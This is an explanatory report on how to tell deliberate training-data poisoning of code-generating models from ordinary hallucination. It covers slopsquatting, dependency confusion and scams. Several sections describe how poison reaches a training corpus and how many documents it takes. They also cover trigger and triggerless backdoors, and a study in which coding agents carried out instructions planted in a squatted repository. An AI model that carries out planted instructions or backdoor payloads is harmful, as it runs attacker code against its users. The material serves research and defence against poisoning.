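# Telling Deliberate Training-Data Poisoning from Ordinary Hallucination in Code-Generating Models

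## What a repeated bad suggestion is, and what could cause it

Code-generating language models sometimes suggest a package that does not exist (a package is reusable software that developers install by name), a web address that belongs to a thief, or a code pattern with a security hole. Some of these bad suggestions appear only once, while others come back nearly every time someone asks. A repeated suggestion may be the model's own mistake, a mistake or fraud it picked up from the web, or the result of an attack in which someone published material so that models would learn from it.

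In September 2023, a user asked ChatGPT for a function in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, that would list the new functions in a file called main.js. The answer relied on a package called ts-migrate-parser and included the command to install it, but no such package existed on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Tests that month gave the same output twice.

In *The Mirage of AI Programming*, Surana, Verma and Patel first suspected that ChatGPT had made up the package name ts-migrate-parser. They then searched the web and found one hit, a text file on GitHub to which someone had added the name on 8 June 2023. They took this as evidence that the name had been in the model's training data. They also allowed that ts-migrate-parser might have been a private package with public documentation. They could not say whether anybody had planted the name on purpose, because outsiders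 do not know what OpenAI trained its models on.

The single hit is weaker evidence than it looks. ChatGPT could have learned the name from a June 2023 file only if its training data ran that late, which Surana and colleagues did not establish. ChatGPT had also been public for half a year by then, so the file's author may have got the name from ChatGPT.

### How a name becomes running code

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word may be one token; a package name is usually several. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If ts-migrate-parser splits into three tokens (the real split may differ), the probability of the whole name is a product:

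P(ts-migrate-parser | request) = P(ts | request) × P(-migrate | request, ts) × P(-parser | request, ts-migrate)

No step in this loop checks the name against a registry. The probabilities come from training, in which the model learns to approximate the distribution of the text and code in its training corpus. A model trained on many package names learns what they look like, so it can assign a high probability to a well-formed name that nobody has ever used.

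Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so many invented names vary from one answer to the next, but others recur. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had produced nonexistent packages and ran each one ten more times. They found that 43% of the names came back in all ten runs and 39% in none. They infer that a model set to always pick the likeliest token would still invent names. Repetition is therefore a sign that the model puts most of its probability on one name, but it doesn't show how the model came to do so.

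The danger also comes from how install commands work. `pip install` fetches whatever package is registered under the exact name given on PyPI, the Python registry, and `npm install` does the same for JavaScript. If nobody has registered the name, the command fails and the developer loses a minute. But Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and that neither registry reviews a first upload.

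Python packages come in two formats, source distributions and pre-built wheels. When pip installs a source distribution, it builds the package by running the package's own code with the user's permissions, before the user has imported anything, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*. The older kind of build script, setup.py, is an ordinary program that can do anything the user can do, a risk that security researchers at Cisco Talos also flag. Wheels skip the build step. npm used to run a JavaScript package's install scripts automatically, but since version 12, released in July 2026, it runs them only if the developer allows it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This removes one opportunity for an attacker, but in either language the package's code still runs once the developer's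 program imports it.

### Hallucination, contamination and poisoning

Researchers use "hallucination" in two senses, and the choice between them determines whether the cases at issue here count as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to plausible falsehoods, but notes that others commonly use it for output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. If a model repeats a wrong package name from a popular tutorial in its training data, that is a hallucination in the first sense but not the second.

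A package hallucination is a reference to a package that did not exist when the model generated the reference. The term describes the output, whatever its cause. For example, ts-migrate-parser was a package hallucination in September 2023 whether ChatGPT had assembled the name from parts or taken it from GitHub. "Invented" is the clearer word for a name that a model assembled without a source.

Contamination is the presence of false or harmful material in a training corpus, regardless of intent. Deliberate poisoning is narrower because it requires someone to place material where a model's makers will use it for training, in order to change what the model does.

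The literature does not distinguish these two very well. Surana and colleagues use the term "unintended data poisoning". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines data poisoning in its glossary as a poisoning attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. By that definition, a thief who fills developer forums with fake documentation might count as a poisoner even if they never thought about models. Including the purpose in the definition distinguishes that thief from an attacker who targets the model.

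Three more terms describe what a poisoner builds. The payload is the output that the attacker wants, such as a package name, a web address or an unsafe line of code. A trigger is a feature of the input that switches the planted behaviour on. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears when its trigger is present and otherwise stays hidden. In experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the trigger was a fixed string and the payload was gibberish: the models wrote normally until the string turned up in the prompt. (As few as 250 planted documents were enough.)

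Triggerless poisoning ties the payload to an ordinary kind of request, with no special marker. For a developer who keeps getting the same bad package in answer to a plain question, it is probably more relevant than a backdoor with a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users get suspicious, so a well-made backdoor should seldom activate for someone who is just asking for a TypeScript function.

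### Four explanations and three questions

Training can lead a model to suggest the same bad item repeatedly in four ways. Three questions, asked in order, distinguish them, and each is needed only if the previous answers haven't settled the cause.

| Explanation | Invented or copied? | Honest or hostile source? | Aimed at people or at models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invented the item | Invented | No source | Does not arise |
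| The model copied an honest error | Copied | Honest | Does not arise |
| The model copied a scam | Copied | Hostile | People |
| The model learned material planted for it | Copied | Hostile | Models |

A model can invent a bad suggestion or copy one from its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that the usual training objective leads to some errors even when the corpus contains none, so invention doesn't require bad data. They classify copied errors as "garbage in, garbage out."

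The two can be hard to tell apart. Churilov found that five models released in 2025 and 2026 still get 3.6–5.0% of their package mentions wrong in this way, lists 104 names that all five produced, and suggests two mechanisms. Models may copy the error from tutorials and posts that call a package by a module name or a nickname, and every company trains on much the same tutorials. Models may also apply a naming convention too broadly. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names like @ember/service, which it ships only inside its main package, and models treat them as separate packages to install. In that case the model introduces the error itself, using a real module name.

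A repeated bad suggestion can come from a source written with no intent to mislead. Examples are a tutorial that refers to a package by a nickname, and the documentation of a private package, which is correct for its intended readers but wrong for everyone else.

A well-documented case of a hostile source occurred in November 2024, when a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency tokens on pump.fun, a trading site with no official programming interface. The script sent the user's private wallet key to a web address that thieves controlled. The user spent several rounds fixing syntax errors with ChatGPT's help, ran the script, and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba et al., 2025) reports that the thieves had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, all sites that programmers trust.

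Chen and colleagues write that the thieves wanted both human developers and AI systems to find the documentation. That may be right, but a thief targeting only people would have posted the same pages on the same sites, so the spread of the pages alone doesn't show that the thieves were also targeting AI systems.

This is the hardest of the three questions because a page of fake documentation changes a model in the same way whoever its author hoped would read it. Nobody can work out the author's purpose by testing the model alone, so the evidence has to come from the material itself and from the people who put it there. Sometimes the material indicates its intended audience. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues made consist of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens, which are no use for deceiving a human reader.

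A fifth possibility involves no training. Live context is everything that a model reads while it answers: the prompt, the project's files, instructions for the coding agent, search results, and documents fetched by a retrieval system. If one of these contains a bad package name, even a sound model may repeat it in every answer for as long as the name stays there. The source may again be honest or hostile. Vassilev and colleagues call the hostile version indirect prompt injection when an attacker uses an outside resource they control to give the model instructions. Chen and colleagues left search tools out of their study as a separate route of attack. Anyone investigating a single incident can't leave them out, and should rule out live context before investigating training.

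### Registration is a separate event

Once a model is known to repeat a nonexistent package name, somebody can register that name. This is called slopsquatting, and it is usually done to publish malware under the name. According to Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting*, Seth Larson coined the word as a play on "typosquatting", the older trick of registering likely misspellings.

*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker asks a model for code, spots a nonexistent package in the answer, publishes malware under that name, and waits for other people to ask something similar. The attacker does not alter the training data or influence the model, which was already producing the name before the malware existed.

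Finding malware in a package whose name a model repeatedly suggests is not evidence that somebody poisoned the model. A slopsquatter can use any name that models repeat, whether the model invented it, learned it from an honest error in a tutorial, or learned it from text planted in its training data.

Churilov reports that, of 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 were on a registry about six months later. At least one of the 25 had carried malware, and another was an empty package that its publisher described as a reservation. Churilov does not infer intent from any of the registrations, because researchers and defenders also reserve names.

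Malware can also come before the suggestion. At least 23 of the names that models suggested in Churilov's study had already hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. Those packages, or pages about them, could have been in the training data, so the models may have copied the names.

The reason a model suggests a particular name can also differ from one model to the next. Spracklen and colleagues warn that a slopsquatter can back up a malicious package with a convincing README file, fake documentation and a GitHub repository. If a later model trains on those pages, it may copy the name from a hostile source, even though an earlier model invented it. Anyone asking what caused a suggestion therefore needs to specify the model and the date.

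### Why the cause matters

The right move for a developer is to avoid installing the package, whatever caused the model to suggest it. The cause matters afterwards, when the developer decides what else to distrust.

An invented package name can do a lot of damage if somebody registers it, but it gives no reason to think that the rest of the model's code is hostile. The model will make similar mistakes at its usual rate, and checking package names catches most of them. An honest error copied from a tutorial is much the same, except that someone can also correct the tutorial.

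A scam that has been copied across sources can affect a model's answers to more than one request. Chen and colleagues built their method on the observation that malicious sources for a given kind of request rarely appear alone, and that a model that has learned from one has probably learned from variants of it. One bad address in a Solana trading script is therefore a reason to check every address the model gives for cryptocurrency work.

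Evidence of deliberate poisoning is worse, because it casts doubt on outputs that look fine. Someone who planted one payload may have planted others, behind triggers that nobody has typed yet. Good results on ordinary tests do little to rule this out. Souly and colleagues note that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because the attacker in their threat model wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. Blocking the one package name that was discovered would leave any other planted behaviour in place.

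## How a model comes to repeat a package name it invented

A model can repeat an invented package name as reliably as a real one, because the naming patterns it has learned often leave only a few plausible names, and sometimes only one.

The clearest demonstration uses GitHub repositories, not packages. A repository's address includes its owner's name and its own name, and people tend to forget the owner. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave six models the names of 15 repositories and asked for the command that downloads ("clones") each one, so the models had to supply the owners themselves. They repeated each request 100 times per model, without the search tools that a coding assistant would add. The models got the address wrong in 0.9% of answers for five famous repositories dating from 2013 to 2018, and in 92.4% of answers for ten popular repositories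 from 2025.

The newest of these was DeepTutor, which the account HKUDS created on 28 December 2025. GPT-5.2 gave its address as deeptutor/deeptutor in 98 of 100 answers. The model's training data ended before the project existed, so it can't have copied the address from a page about the project. No GitHub account called deeptutor existed when the researchers checked. GPT-5.2 seems to have followed the common convention of giving a project's account the same name as the project. All six models did this for some repositories.

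Two models can each be consistent and still disagree. For the repository vibe-kanban, which belongs to the account bloopai, GPT-5.2 answered vibe-kanban/vibe-kanban in all 100 runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered anthropics/vibe-kanban in all 100. Other guesses varied more, with one model giving as many as 91 different addresses for one repository. In 26 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, the model gave the same answer in more than half of the runs, though this count seems to include a few pairings in which that answer was right.

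A model seems to repeat an invented name because it lacks a fact, and supplying that fact usually stops the repetition. In tests with Cursor CLI, a command-line coding assistant, 93.4% of the addresses were right when the assistant searched the web first, and 0.9% were right when it didn't. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched and was always wrong when asked to "clone" a repository called librepods. It searched in 80% of runs and was wrong in 20% when asked to print a command for cloning the same repository.

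### Where invented package names come from

One way a model can invent a package name is by using a module's name instead. In Python, a developer installs a package under one name and often imports a module from it under another. For example, the package opencv-python provides a module called cv2. The import line appears in every file that uses the library, while the install command may appear only once, in the instructions. A model can easily learn the module name better than the package name and put the module name after `pip install`.

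Researchers can make the same mistake. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted the module names of real packages as invented packages, even where the model's import statement was correct. Fixing this in November 2026 removed 144 to 207 mentions per model, and 26 of the 121 Python names that all five models had appeared to invent. Together with some smaller corrections, this lowered every model's measured hallucination rate by about a fifth.

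Another source of invented names is a family of real names with a regular structure. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote JavaScript code for collecting performance data that used two real packages from the OpenTelemetry project, @opentelemetry/sdk-metrics and @opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http, and one that does not exist, @opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger. The project has 170 packages under the same prefix, and the invented name looks like a blend of their usual parts.

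Blends of this kind may explain why invented names are usually not near-misspellings of real ones. Spracklen and colleagues measured the edit distance, the number of single-character changes, between each invented Python name and the nearest real package name. Only 13.4% of the invented names were one or two changes away, and 48.6% were at least six away. They take this as a sign that the cause is more complex than misspelling. But edit distance is a poor test for blends, since a name that joins three familiar words can be far from every registered name.

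Models also mix up languages. Of the Python package names that models invented in Spracklen and colleagues' tests, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, because npm had about 5.1 million packages at the time, but the rest are better described as real names used in the wrong language.

A model that invents package names can still have some information about which names are real. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four recognised their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy. A model can therefore produce a name in code and reject it when asked directly.

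### The arithmetic of repetition

The 2024 baseline comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package references in those samples, 19.7% pointed to packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The models produced 205,474 different nonexistent package names.

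The way the researchers collected the names probably raised these rates. Only 7% of the output contained explicit install commands, so they also asked each model to list the packages that its code or the task required. Their instructions told the model to begin its answer with a package name, so a model that followed them had to name a package even when the task needed none. In Python, 12 of the 13 open-source models had a lower hallucination rate in the install commands they wrote unprompted than overall.

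In the ten-run test, 43% of invented names came back every time and 39% never did. To see how concentrated a model's probability must be for this to happen, suppose that a name has the same chance p of appearing in each run and that the runs are independent. The chance that it appears in all ten is p¹⁰. For this to be one half,

p = (1/2)^(1/10) ≈ 0.933

The probability of generating the name must therefore be about 93% per run. If the name is three tokens long, the probability of each token given the ones before it must average nearly 98%.

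| Chance per run | Appears in all ten runs | Appears in none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost never | 90% |
| 10% | almost never | 35% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% | almost never |
| 93.3% | 50% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | almost never |

In the test, 82% of the invented names reappeared in either all ten repeat runs or none. If the chance of reappearing in each run were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across names, each count from zero to ten would occur for about 9% of them. Most of the invented names were therefore either the model's consistent answer to that prompt or something it was unlikely to produce again.

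The 43% figure describes the invented names that people run into, not all the names a model could invent. Spracklen and colleagues started from prompts that had already produced an invented name, so their sample favours names that repeat. A name with a 95% chance of appearing in each run is 95 times as likely to turn up in that first run as a name with a 1% chance.

Temperature may have favoured them further. This setting controls how randomly the software picks from the model's probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives one token 51% and another 49%, the software picks the first 51% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 98% of the time at 0.01.

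Spracklen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 for writing code but to 0.01 for listing packages. If the ten-run test used the same settings, 43% probably overestimates how often an invented name would recur in an ordinary chat. However, a name that appears at a temperature of 0.01 is very close to the model's first choice at every token, so an unlucky draw can't explain it.

Spracklen and colleagues also tried three standard filters that exclude unlikely tokens, and the hallucination rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. If most invented names came from unlikely tokens, the filters should have lowered the rate. Raising the temperature made every model invent more names. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose slightly between temperatures 0 and 1 and steeply between 1 and 2, where it reached 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4. At the highest temperatures, the open-source models named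 more nonexistent packages than real ones. Extra randomness therefore produces more invented names, but reducing it does not eliminate the ones a model already favors.

### When several models invent the same name

In the 2024 data, 81% of the nonexistent names were each generated by only one of the 16 models. Spracklen and colleagues found this surprising, because several of the models belonged to the same family and presumably shared training data. It is consistent with the GitHub results, where GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each repeatedly gave the same wrong owner for vibe-kanban, but the owner differed between the two models.

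Churilov repeated the study in April 2026 with DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered about 40,000 of Spracklen and colleagues' prompts once, for 199,840 answers in total. In November 2026 Churilov checked the names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov counted a name as absent only if all the checks agreed, and as a hallucination only if it had not existed when the model produced it.

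Invented names made up 3.63% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate, and 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. The lowest rate is close to the 3.59% of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024. Depending on the model, between 2.15% and 3.39% of answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five models with openly available weights, performed about as well as the commercial ones.

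The comparison with 2024 is only approximate, despite the decimals. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while most of the 2024 names came from asking models to list packages. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. GPT-5.4-mini declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, which may have removed some of the harder ones.

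All five models invented package names more often in Python (4.4–5.9% of mentions) than in JavaScript (1.7–2.9%), the reverse of what the 2024 study found. Churilov suggests that Python's mixture of naming styles gives a model more ways to combine parts into a wrong name. Some of the gap may also be measurement error, because Churilov's list for recognising module names has only about 1,157 entries, and correct imports of less common packages still count as inventions.

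Churilov compared the models' invented names using Jaccard similarity, the number of names that two lists share divided by the number of distinct names in the two lists together. The average over all pairs of models was 0.219, which for two lists of equal length means that each model shares about 36% of its invented names with the other. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the most in common, with 344 shared names out of 1,005.

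All five models invented the same 104 names, which make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study but 42% of the hallucinated mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Each of these names appeared 26 times on average, compared with fewer than two for the others. The study ran each prompt only once per model, so the repeats came from different requests, which the ten-run test did not measure. Part of this pattern is expected, because a name that appears often has more chances to turn up in all five models. Still, a developer who gets an invented name from one model has a fair chance of getting the same name from another company's model.

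The shared names also look more like real ones. Of the 104, 54 are a single character away from a registered package, and these account for 58% of the group's mentions. That again is weaker evidence than it looks, because the registries are so full that many plausible names have a close neighbour by chance. (When Churilov allowed two changes instead of one, 81 of the 104 names matched something.)

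Churilov could not tell whether the models had copied the shared names from the same tutorials or invented them by extending the same naming convention, even for the pair of models with the largest overlap. The GitHub experiment shows that convention alone can lead models to the same name, since all six used the doubled form for projects too new to have been in their training data. Shared tutorials probably account for some of the 104 names as well, so not all of them should be treated as inventions.

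### Registered names and names with a past

Spira and colleagues also tested how well squatting on an invented name works. Five of the six models gave librepods/librepods as the address of the librepods project in 76–87% of runs, so the researchers registered that account. They briefly put up a repository containing instructions for coding agents, then asked six coding assistants to clone the project. Depending on the assistant, 7 to 20 of 20 attempts fetched the researchers' repository, and 20–65% of attempts ended with the assistant carrying out the planted instructions. This attack works through text the assistant reads while working, and the models' training data contributed only by lacking the right address.

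Few invented package names have actually been registered. About 1% of Churilov's names were registered in six months. Churilov was able to test whether publishing invented names attracts squatters because the list of names that all five models had seemed to invent was accidentally online from 30 April to 7 November 2026. Of the 104 listed names that remained after later corrections, one was registered in that time (1.0%), compared with 24 of the 2,178 other names (1.1%). In the main comparison, which matched names by length and by how often models produced them, 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished names were registered.

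This doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe. With so few names, the test could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more. Few people may have seen the list, which had 20 recorded downloads from an open archive and one public copy on GitHub. An attacker also doesn't need someone else's list, since Churilov estimates that producing one from scratch costs about $1,160.

At least 23 of the names had been used for malware before the study, so the models may have memorized them rather than invented them. On npm, 13 of the names belonged to malicious packages that the registry had already replaced with harmless placeholders. On PyPI, ten had malware records dating from before 2026, and the packages were gone. The models could have learned the names from the packages' registry pages or from security researchers' reports about the packages.

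A model and a malware publisher could also arrive at the same name by coincidence, because malware packages often have names that resemble popular ones, and models' invented names tend to as well. One way to tell would be to compare the date each package appeared with each model's training cutoff, since a model whose training data ended before the package existed can't have learned the name from it. Churilov did not make this comparison, and Churilov's rules exclude these names from the hallucination rates in any case.

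Memorized names of deleted packages seem to account for few of the nonexistent names that models produce. Spracklen and colleagues compiled a list of 12,871 packages that had been available on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but had since disappeared. Only 133 of the 76,489 nonexistent Python names that their models produced (0.17%) were on the list, far fewer than they had expected. The test did not cover names that models picked up from private projects or from mistakes in tutorials. Neither package study searched the models' training data, so an unknown share of the names in both may have been copied from it.

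### The npm flood of August 2026

In early August 2026, someone published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The security site OpenSourceMalware attributed the names to AI in the title of its report, *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, but the text says only that the names "appear to" be slopsquatted or randomly generated. The report does not mention asking any model for code to see whether the names came up. On 8 August, the French technology site Clubic presented the link to AI as fact in the headline of a report by Loupia (2026), *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* ("Nearly 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations").

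Other security companies described the same packages without mentioning invented names. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 789 of the packages, spread over many disposable accounts. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) reports that many names combined terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (buy now, pay later) with other words, and that the attacker seemed to be automating the process.

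A more convincing explanation is that the attacker was targeting one bank. CloudSEK's *TXTBOOK* (2026) counts 993 packages and traces at least 850 of the names to internal software at T-Bank, a Russian bank formerly called Tinkoff. The method is dependency confusion, an older attack in which an attacker publishes a public package under the name of a company's private one. If the company's tools are set up carelessly, they fetch the public package instead. Some of the names contain the paths of internal services, such as "sme.rko.conversionpayments.web", which CloudSEK argues nobody could have guessed.

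The malware is even stronger evidence. According to CloudSEK, its second stage looks up the bank's internal package server and continues only if the server answers. A slopsquatter would have little reason to include this check, because they would want the malware to run on the computer of any developer who followed a model's bad advice. OpenSourceMalware had found the same server's address in the code but thought it might be a connectivity test or a decoy.

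Records in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also suggest a link to the bank Tinkoff. *MAL-2026-12256* (2026) describes one package name as an imitation of an internal Tinkoff namespace, and *MAL-2026-12276* (2026) calls another consistent with dependency confusion. *MAL-2026-12847* (2026) covers a package called bigops-tinkoff-telephony-mock, which connects the "bigops" prefix to the bank.

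None of these reports shows a model suggesting any of the names. A model might produce some of the plainer ones, such as bigops-api, but the attack would work even if it didn't. Testing whether models invent these names requires models with training cutoffs before August 2026, because later ones may have learned the names from reports about the flood.

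## How planted training data makes a model repeat an attacker's choice

An attacker can make a model repeat a chosen command or unsafe line of code by planting text in its training data. For this to work, a crawler must collect the text, the model's makers must keep it when they clean the data, and the model must learn from it. What the model learns must then survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models, so it shows what planting can achieve, not how often anyone does it.

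### From a public page to a training corpus

Developers of large models take much of their training text from web crawls such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An attacker can get text into a crawl without owning a website, for example by commenting on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would reach a training corpus. They simulated the attack without posting on real sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl, replaced the comments on them with planted questions and answers, and ran the pages through the cleaning steps used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

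They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters then removed pages that broke rules on length, symbols and repetition, pages that weren't in English, and pages that a quality classifier scored too low. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all the filters. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds is the product of the three rates:

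P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,300 would have comments. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting tools could do this. They chose 250 because Souly and colleagues had found 250 documents sufficient. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, but the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 comments might not be enough even for the same attack.

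The filters mostly removed pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, only slightly more than the 5.5% that passed with poisoned comments. The filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment gets through depends largely on the text around it.

Attackers can't use advertisements to plant text in Common Crawl, because it saves each page before the scripts that load the ads have run. Some model makers also make poisoning harder by having a language model rephrase web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rephrasing removed strange strings such as gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims written in ordinary language.

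These estimates come from one cleaning pipeline, and AI companies' crawlers and filters may behave differently. Some sites may also block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal. Attackers have a more direct route into code models, which also learn from public repositories, where an attacker can publish whole files. Graf and colleagues did not measure how much code planted there would survive.

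### How many planted documents it takes

Planted documents begin to affect a model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If many documents contain the same payload after the same trigger, the model becomes more likely to output that payload after the trigger.

Earlier researchers measured poison as a share of the corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, mostly used 0.1%, which would be a billion tokens in a trillion-token corpus. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows with the corpus or stays fixed. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data.

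The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. When they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

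A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to change what the model writes after the trigger. However, the language-switching backdoor still slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues kept training on clean text alone.

Planting a bad package may take more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, cautions in its summary that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors in code than to produce gibberish. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any pages into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

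More demanding behaviours seem to need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach a 4-billion-parameter agent to make hidden tool calls, which are requests to run other software. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But when they outnumbered the clean examples, the model also made the calls without the trigger, so the backdoor was no longer hidden.

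### Planting without a trigger

Researchers have studied triggerless poisoning in code models since at least 2020, when *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues) showed that a few planted files could make an autocomplete tool suggest insecure code. In one example, the poisoned tool suggested ECB, a weak encryption mode, to programmers using common encryption functions. The attack could also target a particular repository or developer, making the insecure suggestion much more likely in their files.

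Security scanners can find insecure code in training data if it looks like code. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) hid it in docstrings, descriptive text in Python files that scanners usually skip. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned. The model suggested the insecure code at least once in ten tries for 41.25% of relevant prompts, averaged across four security weaknesses. The rate was similar, 41.88%, when the poison was in ordinary code.

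TrojanPuzzle also describes an attack of the same name, which left part of the payload out of the planted files. The model learned to copy the missing piece from the developer's own code, where it normally appears. This worked for 20.42% of prompts within ten tries and 38.54% within fifty. Searching the training data for the complete payload would not find these files, so an empty result doesn't rule out poisoning.

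Researchers disagree about what counts as a trigger. Aghakhani and colleagues call the surrounding code a "trigger context", whereas *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) treats attacks tied to ordinary import statements as having no explicit trigger. The second usage is more helpful for diagnosis because a developer could get the payload without typing anything unusual.

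Triggerless poisoning looks much like an ordinary recurring error, because everyone who makes a certain kind of request can keep getting the same unsafe suggestion. Before Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned their model, it already suggested insecure file-handling code at least once in ten tries for 12.5% of the test prompts. The unsafe pattern alone was therefore weak evidence of poisoning, and only comparison with the clean model showed how much the poison had added.

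The payload that Aghakhani and colleagues found hardest to plant was also the rarest, appearing seven times in the 18,310 GitHub repositories they collected. Two easier payloads appeared 87 and 504 times. The researchers think the payload was hard to plant because it was rare. If so, a package name that appears nowhere else may be harder to plant than an unsafe function that many programs already use.

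Triggerless poison also has to compete with clean text on the same subject. Graf and colleagues tested this by planting preferences, such as Citroen over Renault, in up to 0.1% of training tokens. At the highest rate, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons after pretraining, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations cut this gap from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the gap fell only from 18.6 points to 7.4.

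Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that planted preferences survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing which difference between the experiments mattered, but both show that triggerless poison can affect a model after pretraining.

### A backdoor that survives later training

After pretraining, model makers usually train a model on example conversations, then on preferences between answers, and sometimes on tasks whose results a computer can check. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a dangerous backdoor could survive all three stages when their data was clean.

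Researchers trained models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about half a million short documents. Later training stages turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing terminal commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it, so the attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again.

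The experiment used two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally in requests from people at Anthropic.

Hu and colleagues also wrote the poison in two forms, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations were sample conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as a note about a code change, that stated the link between trigger and payload as fact.

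Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. With the path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts after declarations and for 3.2% after demonstrations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a planted reply pattern but don't correct something the model has learned as a fact. So the source of a planted command may look like ordinary technical documentation, with no sample conversation or strange text.

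The results for declarations, averaged over three training runs after all the later training, were as follows.

| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with the payload at least once in 32 tries | Tries with the payload |
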